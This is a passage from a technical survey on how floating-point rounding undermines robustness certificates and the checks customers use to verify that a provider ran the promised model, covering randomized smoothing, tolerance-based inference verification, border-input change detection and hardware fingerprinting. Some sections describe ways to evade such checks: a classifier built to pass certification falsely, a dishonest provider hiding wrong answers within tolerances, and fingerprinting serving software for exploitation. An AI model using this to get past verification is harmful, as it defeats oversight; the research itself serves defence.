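Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022), in *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, found violations of robustness certificates for unaltered test images and ordinary classifiers. For a linear classifier, the exact distance to the boundary is $|w \cdot x + b| / \|w\|_2$. Rounding can make the computed distance slightly too large, so the certificate also covers a thin shell where the decision has already changed. Jin et al. searched this shell for inputs that flip the decision.

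The size of a change also has to be computed, and rounding can make it look smaller than it is, so they counted successes in two ways. The looser count uses the size computed with ordinary software. The stricter count uses a guaranteed upper limit on the true size, so each success under it proves that the certificate was wrong.

| Classifier | Looser count | Stricter count |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, random weights | about 50% | about 5% |
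| Linear, pairs of handwritten digits | up to 23.24% | up to 0.16% |
| Network with 100 hidden units, mixed-integer verifier | 15.83% | – |
| Network with one hidden unit, β-CROWN | 2.6% | – |

The neural network results use only the looser count, so some of the successes may come from how the change was measured and not from the certificate. For linear classifiers, which have both counts, the looser one is at least ten times as high.

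Most of the violations are also tiny. For one handwritten digit, the computed radius was wrong only in the 13th decimal place, which would rarely matter in practice. However, no single constant can be subtracted from every radius to make the results safe for all models. Jin and colleagues constructed a linear classifier for which the error in the radius reached about 1,000. The relative error was still minute, because the radius itself was above $10^{16}$, but subtracting 0.1 would not have made the radius safe.

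### Smoothing with rounded noise

Randomised smoothing classifies many noisy copies of a picture and derives a certified radius from how often the top class wins. The mathematics makes no assumption about the network, so the network's own rounding errors should be harmless. Voráček and Hein (2022), in *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic*, found a problem in how the noise is added, before the network runs.

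Their smallest example classifies a single number $x$. The classifier subtracts a constant $a$, adds it back, and returns class 1 if the result is exactly $x$:

$$F_a(x) = 1 \quad \text{if } (x \ominus a) \oplus a = x, \qquad F_a(x) = 0 \quad \text{otherwise}.$$

The circles mean that the computer rounds after each operation. The answer is always 1 in exact arithmetic, but in floating point it depends on the last digits of $x$, which partly reflect how the computer produced $x$.

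Voráček and Hein set $a = 210/255$, or about 0.82, and used noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. All 100,000 noisy copies of $a$ received class 1, which gave a certified radius of 1.26. But only 46% of the noisy copies of 0 received class 1, so the smoothed classifier assigns 0 to the other class. Since 0 is just 0.82 away from $a$, well within the certified radius, the certificate is false.

The proof behind smoothing relies on overlap. If two pictures are close, almost any noisy copy of one could also have come from the other, so samples from the first contain information about the second. Rounding breaks this. For most pixel values, there is another value at most two brightness steps away that could have produced no more than 99% of the same noisy results. If a picture has 1,536 such values, the chance that a noisy copy could have come from the altered picture is at most

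$$0.99^{1536} \approx 0.0000002.$$

There is about a 2% chance that even one of 100,000 noisy copies could have come from the neighbour. Without further assumptions about the network, the samples therefore contain almost no information about the neighbour.

Voráček and Hein used this to design a classifier for CIFAR-10 pictures in two classes. It had a certified accuracy of 100% on 1,000 test pictures at an L2 radius of 3, yet every picture had an adversarial example within a distance of 1. They raised the possibility that a dishonest company could pass a certification test this way if it knew the test pictures in advance. They found no meaningful discrepancy in the classifiers they tested that weren't designed to cheat.

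The repair is to draw each noisy pixel directly from a list of whole brightness levels, with probabilities computed to high precision, instead of adding floating-point noise to the picture. Every noisy copy then consists of whole numbers and carries no hidden trace of the original picture. In the small example, this shrinks the certified radius from 1.26 to 0.6, which is below the distance of 0.82 to the other class.

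This adds little time if the program draws the noise once and reuses it for all pictures. Certifying a CIFAR-10 picture then takes 9.87 seconds instead of 9.82. Drawing fresh noise each time raises this to 31.70 seconds, and on ImageNet it raises the time from 8.65 to 129 seconds. On 500 CIFAR-10 pictures, the share certified at each radius changed by at most 0.4 percentage points. The method suits pictures because their values are already whole numbers, while inputs with arbitrary real values need more work.

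The repaired certificate applies to the network as it ran, including its rounding errors. On another machine, a few noisy copies of the input may receive a different label. If a share $q$ of the copies change label, the top class's probability $p_A$ falls by at most $q$, so a certificate that allows for a drop of $q$ remains valid on that machine.

### Making the proof fit the program

Interval arithmetic with outward rounding is the most direct remedy for other kinds of certificate. The program replaces every number with an interval, and after each operation it rounds the lower end down and the upper end up, so the true value is always inside. For example, $1 + 2^{-8}$ isn't a BF16 number, so the result would be the interval from 1 to 1.0078125. For a certified radius, the program reports the lower end. With this change, the attack by Jin and colleagues on random linear classifiers never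 succeeded under either count. They didn't test interval arithmetic on neural networks, where the intervals can become much wider.

A robustness bound based on Lipschitz constants could also account for rounding, since these constants limit how much later layers can magnify an error. This is practical for networks designed to have small constants. For the ordinary deep networks used with smoothing, Voráček and Hein put the product of the layers' constants between about $10^{30}$ and $10^{130}$, which is too large to give a useful bound on the effect of even a $10^{-8}$ error.

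Exact solvers avoid rounding by working with fractions, but Jia and Rinard expect them to be too slow for neural networks. An exact proof would also apply only to a network that runs in exact arithmetic, and Jia and Rinard knew of no deep-learning library that offers exact arithmetic.

Even a verifier that rounds outward may be unsound for the deployed network. Slides by the car-parts maker Continental (2026) illustrate this by adding $2^{53}$, 1 and 1, whose exact sum is $2^{53} + 2$.

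| Order | 64-bit result | Interval with outward rounding |
|---|---|---|
| $(2^{53} + 1) + 1$ | $2^{53}$ | $2^{53}$ to $2^{53} + 4$ |
| $(1 + 1) + 2^{53}$ | $2^{53} + 2$ | exactly $2^{53} + 2$ |

A verifier that adds the small numbers first gets an interval containing the exact real-number result. But if the customer's machine starts with the large number, it returns $2^{53}$, which is outside that interval.

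One way to close this gap is to fix the order of operations in the deployed program and verify exactly that program, but then a new chip or software update invalidates the proof. The other is to use a bound that holds for every order, such as the worst-case bound $\gamma_{n-1} \sum_i |x_i|$ for a sum of $n$ numbers. This bound grows with the length of the sum, so the verifier will certify fewer inputs, and it doesn't cover methods such as Winograd's, which compute different intermediate quantities. Continental has announced two verifiers, FPSoundIBP and FPSoundSymbolic, that account for the order of operations.

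Coarse number grids offer a more complete solution. Suppose every activation is a multiple of $s_0$ and every weight a multiple of $s_1$. Every exact sum of products is then a multiple of $s_0 s_1$. If no implementation is ever off by more than $E$, and

$$s_0 s_1 > 2E,$$

then rounding to the nearest multiple recovers the exact answer on every machine. With $s_0 = s_1 = 1/16$, for example, the multiples are 0.0039 apart, so any error below 0.0019 disappears. Integer arithmetic has the same advantage, because integer addition gives the same result in any order as long as the numbers don't overflow. The cost is a less expressive network. Jia and Rinard note that researchers have studied robust training and verification much less for such networks than for ordinary ones.

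### How much deviation should a check allow?

Rounding also makes it harder for customers to check that a provider ran the promised model. Requiring identical bits would reject honest results from a different GPU, but allowing too large a difference could let a changed answer through.

TAO, the system by Yao and colleagues, sets a separate tolerance for each operation, based on the differences they measured between four types of GPU with 50 inputs per model. For operation $i$, let $Q_p$ be the value that $p$ percent of the differences don't exceed. The tolerance is

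$$\tau_i(p) = 3 \max_{j,k,s} Q_p\big(|y_i^{(j,s)} - y_i^{(k,s)}|\big),$$

where $y_i^{(j,s)}$ is the output on GPU $j$ for input $s$. They calculate this for 22 percentiles, such as the 1st, 50th and 100th, and do the same for relative differences. The factor of 3 allows for inputs that the calibration didn't include.

Suppose half the outputs of an operation differ by at most 0.000001 between honest machines, and the largest difference is 0.00002. The tolerances are three times these values, or 0.000003 at the median and 0.00006 at the maximum. A result in which every output is off by 0.00002 is within the maximum tolerance but exceeds the median tolerance. Checking many percentiles therefore rules out widespread deviations that a check on the maximum alone would permit.

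If a challenger reruns the model and finds a difference outside the tolerance, the two sides narrow the dispute down to one operation whose inputs they agree on. The system first checks whether the provider's result is within a theoretical limit on rounding error. If it is, several independent participants rerun the operation and vote using the tighter measured tolerance. The software settings that TAO needs add 0.3% to the running time of Qwen3-8B. A dispute takes the challenger about as much computation as 0.4 to 1.2 ordinary runs.

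Yao and colleagues tested how often a dishonest provider could produce a chosen wrong answer by making changes within each kind of limit. The ranges in the table cover five groups of wrong answers, from those closest to the model's own choice to those furthest from it.

| Limit | BERT-large | ResNet-152 | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured tolerance, up to threefold scaling | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Theoretical limit, random rounding errors | 0% | 0% | 0.6–2.4% |
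| Theoretical limit, worst case | 14.6–58.6% | 0% | 6.4–12.6% |

An honest provider's results always stay within the worst-case limit, but the limit is so loose that a wrong answer often can too. The measured tolerance blocked every attempt to pass off a wrong answer, and when it was scaled threefold, the average attempt closed at most 12% of the logit gap. An honest run could exceed this tolerance because it comes from a sample, but none did in tests on 1,000 inputs, which suggests the true rate is below about 0.3%. The tolerances apply to FP32 on those four Nvidia GPUs, and another chip or number format would need its own calibration.

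### Honest error and harmful changes

Whether any tolerance can work depends on two quantities. Let $e$ be the largest difference between two honest computations, and $d$ the size of the smallest change to an intermediate result that alters the decision. The tolerance $\tau$ must be at least $e$, or the check will reject honest work. A harmful change moves the provider's result by at least $d$, but the checker's own rounding may hide up to $e$ of that, so the check is certain to notice only if $d - e > \tau$. Together these conditions require

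$$d > 2e.$$

As with certificates, a guarantee is sound only if its margin exceeds the numerical deviation of the system that is actually run.

Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Trusting What You Cannot See*, compared the two quantities directly. Their system, AFTUNE, records a model's activations every few layers. A part of a processor that the provider can't tamper with later recomputes some of the blocks of layers between recordings and compares the results with the recorded activations. The check measures the difference relative to the size of the recorded vector, $\|\hat y - y\|_2 / \|y\|_2$. They tested the system on the language models Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-14B and on two image models.

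In many BF16 configurations, the smallest activation changes that altered a decision were within or near the range of honest recomputation error, so no threshold could reliably separate the two. In FP32, honest error was three to four orders of magnitude smaller and far below the smallest harmful change in every configuration tested. Jin, Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend FP32 as the minimum precision for checking a model's answers. They found that 64-bit arithmetic widened the gap further than the check needs.

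Honest error also grows with the number of layers in a block, because the recomputation has more steps in which to drift. Shorter blocks allow a tighter tolerance but require the provider to record more data. For Llama-3.1-8B, recording every layer added 14% to the time per answer, while recording every fourth layer added 4%.

Changes to the model's weights were easier to distinguish from rounding error. Even in BF16, the smallest weight changes that produced a chosen wrong answer were orders of magnitude larger than the error from honestly recomputing the weights.

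The wide separation in FP32 was found on the tested inputs and can't hold for every input. The smallest harmful change shrinks with the logit gap, so $d$ falls below $2e$ in any format when the near-tie is close enough. At the closest ties, two honest machines may give different answers, and a check has no basis for rejecting either. A provider could report the logit gap with each answer, and the customer could treat a choice as undecided when the gap is smaller than the deviation between honest machines.

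## What are near-boundary inputs useful for?

A change to a model that leaves most of its answers the same can still alter its answer to a prompt whose top two tokens are nearly tied. Customers can use such prompts to monitor a model they don't control. Providers sometimes replace a model, compress it to save money or move it to other machines without telling anyone. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) mentions faults in Anthropic's infrastructure in 2025 that affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at their peak and went undetected for weeks. The paper's method detects changes using border inputs, which are prompts for which the model has more than one top token, and needs only the first token of each reply.

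### Why a tie makes a good detector

When a language model picks tokens at random, a setting called the temperature, $\tau$, controls how strongly it favours the likeliest ones. The software divides every logit by $\tau$ before it applies the softmax function. With two candidate tokens and a logit gap of $g$, the leading token has the probability

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-g/\tau}}.$$

Suppose a change in the model shifts the gap by a small amount $\Delta$. The probability then moves by about $p(1-p)\Delta/\tau$. This is the signal. The noise comes from the random choice of token, which has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ for a single reply. Dividing the signal by the noise and squaring gives

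$$\frac{p(1-p)\,\Delta^2}{\tau^2}.$$

At an exact tie, $p$ is one half at every temperature, so the ratio is $\Delta^2/4\tau^2$ and grows without limit as $\tau$ approaches zero. For any nonzero gap $g$, $p(1-p)$ is roughly $e^{-g/\tau}$ at low temperatures. This shrinks much faster than $1/\tau^2$ grows, so the ratio falls to zero.

Chauvin and colleagues prove this for any number of tokens and call it a phase transition. They also prove that, for small changes, this ratio and the number of replies determine how well the best possible test performs. The table uses their formula to show how many replies that test needs to detect a shift of 0.01 nats with a 5% false-alarm rate and a 5% miss rate.

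| Temperature | Exact tie | Gap of 1 nat |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 430,000 | 550,000 |
| 0.1 | 4,300 | 24 million |
| 0.01 | 43 | more than 10⁴⁴ |

The theorem requires that the change shifts the tied logits by different amounts, which is true of almost every possible change to the weights.

### Finding border inputs and testing them again

A customer who can't see the logits can still see whether replies vary. The B3IT method sends a random one-token prompt three times at temperature zero and keeps the prompt if the replies differ. A prompt with two equally likely replies passes this test three times out of four. If 2% of prompts have two equally likely replies, finding one takes about 200 requests.

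The software then collects 50 replies to each border input as a reference. To check for a change later, it sends five border inputs three times each and compares the replies with the reference. If the model is the same, both tokens should still appear. After a change, usually only one of them appears. When both tokens are equally likely, three replies to one input agree by chance a quarter of the time, so checking a single input would cause many false alarms. With five inputs, this happens for all of them only about once in a thousand checks.

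Chauvin and colleagues tested B3IT on nine open models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters, which they altered by further training, removing weights or adding noise to the weights. They measured how often the test gave a changed model a higher difference score from the reference than an unchanged one, so guessing scores 0.5. B3IT scored 0.9, with hourly checks costing $2.20 a year at GPT-4.1 prices. The best earlier method that uses only text scored 0.61 at the same cost and 0.88 at $67 a year. B3IT still scored 0.87 when the change was a single training step on one example. A method that uses log-probabilities did slightly better, but many services don't return them.

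Border inputs were common on commercial services. Chauvin and colleagues searched 131 endpoints (an endpoint is one model offered by one provider), covering 78 models and 34 providers. They found at least one border input on 73% of endpoints using 1,000 prompts per endpoint, and on 78% using 2,000 prompts and extra tokens for models that reason before answering. They left out expensive endpoints, so the results are weaker evidence about the most capable models, although an earlier search had found border inputs for GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The method fails if a service hides the model's reasoning, because the customer then never sees the first token.

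A separate trial checked 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and detected lasting changes on eight. Together AI's public notices directly confirmed one of these changes, the redirection of requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different model with 14 billion parameters. New GPUs or a software update can also shift near-ties, so an alarm indicates a change but doesn't identify its cause.

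### Exact ties and rounding

The theorem describes temperatures that approach zero, but the search runs at exactly zero, which normally means greedy decoding. Chen and Gong (2026), in *Logit Leakage through Floating-Point Bias Addition*, model greedy decoding with a fixed order for breaking ties, so an exact tie always produces the same token. For the output to vary, the logits must differ between requests, and on a shared server the changing batch size can cause this. In their tests on open models, Chauvin and colleagues mixed their prompts with simulated traffic to reproduce the effect.

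Exact ties still matter, because BF16 makes them common. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (2026) reports a cluster of BF16 gaps at exactly zero and none between zero and the format's first step. In *FACT* (2026), speculative and ordinary decoding chose different tokens at 128 of 12,800 positions in BF16. At all 128, the top two logits were at most two BF16 steps apart, and at about 92% of them the logits were exactly tied. In a separate FP32 test, the two methods agreed at all 52,224 positions.

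In *Fingerprinting Inference Systems of Large Language Models*, for example, Wimbauer, Möller and colleagues (2026) asked a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model in BF16 whether England lost a game in the 1966 World Cup, running it on three combinations of software and GPU.

| Serving software and GPU | Yes | No | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGLang, A100 | 37.75% | 62.24% | 0.5 nats |
| SGLang, H100 | 49.99% | 49.99% | 0 |
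| TensorRT-LLM, H100 | 56.22% | 43.78% | 0.25 nats |

All three gaps are multiples of 0.125, the BF16 step for logits between 16 and 32.

At temperature zero, rounding takes over the role of the temperature. If rounding moves the gap by about $\sigma$ between requests, only prompts with gaps of about $\sigma$ or less give varying replies. A change in the model becomes easy to detect once it shifts the gap by about $\sigma$, so the sensitivity is high but not unlimited, unlike in the theorem. Less rounding noise would make each border input more sensitive but also harder to find.

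Chauvin and colleagues also tested whether border inputs on one endpoint tend to be border inputs on another. When both endpoints served the same model, border inputs on the first had 2.4 times the odds of being border inputs on the second, compared with other prompts. When the models differed, the odds ratio was only 1.07. This low ratio suits the method, since a border input for the old model is unlikely to be one for its replacement.

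The first figure is surprisingly low. If 2% of other prompts are border inputs on the second endpoint, odds 2.4 times as high give a rate of only 4.7%. Border inputs would carry over far more often if they depended on the weights alone. But providers run the same model in different number formats and on different hardware and software, and any of these can change a gap by more than the width of a near-tie.

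### What if replies stop varying?

Batch-invariant kernels would remove the variation that B3IT looks for. All three replies to each prompt would be identical at temperature zero, so the search would find no border inputs. Chauvin and colleagues didn't test this, but one of their results may be an example. For DeepSeek-V3.2, they found 157 border inputs among 333 prompts on the provider DeepInfra and none among 2,000 on DeepSeek's own service. DeepSeek runs its later V4 models on batch-invariant kernels, but it isn't clear whether V3.2 used them too. Storing replies and reusing them for repeated prompts would produce the same result.

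At a temperature slightly above zero, the choice between tied tokens would again be random, and the theorem would then apply directly. Chauvin and colleagues found that higher temperatures made border inputs easier to find but less selective.

If replies were deterministic, a customer would also need to send each prompt only once, because any different reply would show that the model or its computation had changed. Near-tied prompts would still be the most sensitive, but the customer would need another way to find them. Log-probabilities would show directly how close each tie is. Chen and Gong show that if a service hides log-probabilities but lets users raise or lower the scores of chosen tokens, users can work out the hidden logits from the replies alone.

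### Recognising the hardware

Near-boundary inputs can also help tell apart machines that assign them different labels. Schlögl and colleagues showed in 2021 that exact output probabilities sorted nine CPU environments into four groups for a small digit classifier and six for each of two larger networks. The predicted labels were normally the same in every environment, so the researchers needed boundary samples to tell processors apart by label alone.

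The owner of a licensed model could use such pictures to check that a customer runs it only on approved hardware. In their second paper, Schlögl and colleagues couldn't choose in advance which of four processor types a picture would single out, so the owner has to repeat the search. For the hardest type to single out, 40 attempts on Fashion-MNIST or 85 on CIFAR-10 give a 99% chance of success. The pictures should also look ordinary, because a dishonest customer could send obvious test pictures to the approved machine and everything else to a different one. Random one-token prompts like those in B3IT would be easy to recognise.

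A fingerprint can also identify the machine that prepared a computation instead of the one that ran it. TensorFlow Lite, a version of TensorFlow for small devices, prepares a plan of the computation that other machines can run. In tests on three processors, Schlögl and colleagues found that one plan gave identical results on all of them, while plans prepared on different processors gave different results even when run on the same one.

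*Hardware and Software Platform Inference* (Zhang, Foerster and colleagues, 2024) extended the idea to GPUs. Its border images distinguished an RTX 8000 from an A100, but not from an RTX 2080 Ti, which is similar enough to the RTX 8000 to produce identical results. The same search was unstable for language models because tokens can't change gradually, and it needed too much memory for large models.

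For language models they used the logits instead. They asked the model for random words, recorded the 256 highest logits for each token and split each logit into its sign, exponent and fraction. A classifier then learned which patterns belonged to which combination of GPU, number format and attention routine. It distinguished 18 combinations with 83.9% accuracy, compared with 5.6% for guessing. It identified every BF16 combination perfectly but the FP16 ones only 64 to 74% of the time. In a test with 16 combinations served by SGLang, accuracy was 99.1%.

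These results depend on knowing the model, seeing its logits and matching the batch size. When Zhang and colleagues trained the classifier on some language models and tested it on others, it distinguished four number formats with 23 to 60% accuracy, compared with 25% for guessing.

Wimbauer and colleagues needed only text. Besides asking yes-or-no questions, they prompted models to recall a string of rare characters, find a number in a long text or repeat a sentence 100 times. They tested three models on 30 combinations of serving software, attention routine and GPU. The table shows the average accuracy for each component.

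| Component | Temperature 0 | 0.3 | 0.9 | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serving software | 100% | 80% | 76% | 25% |
| Attention routine | 100% | 71% | 46% | 17% |
| GPU type | 100% | 78% | 58% | 33% |

As few as 113 prompts were enough for the perfect scores. But at temperature zero, the classifier only had to match replies to those already recorded from the same 30 systems. When the batch size differed from those in training, accuracy ranged from 68% to 99%, depending on the model and component.

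An attacker could use near-boundary inputs to learn which serving software a company runs, then exploit that software's known security flaws. The attacker has to know the model and its hidden instructions and must have collected replies from similar systems. Collecting those replies is hard if the company uses its own software. Wimbauer and colleagues consider limiting the number and length of prompts the easiest defence, although an attacker can get round the limit by using several accounts.

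Customers and regulators could use the same method to check which hardware a provider runs, but a fingerprint identifies a class of machines, not a particular one. In a table from *Locking Machine Learning Models into Hardware* (2024), the A40, RTX A6000 and RTX 3090 Ti share a fingerprint when they run the same software, and the A6000's fingerprint changes with the version of PyTorch. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) proposes rounding differences as an extra signal of the GPU type, but describes them as "not a secure binding". Cankaya's program reproduced the rounding of several Nvidia GPUs on an ordinary CPU, so a provider could also forge the signal.
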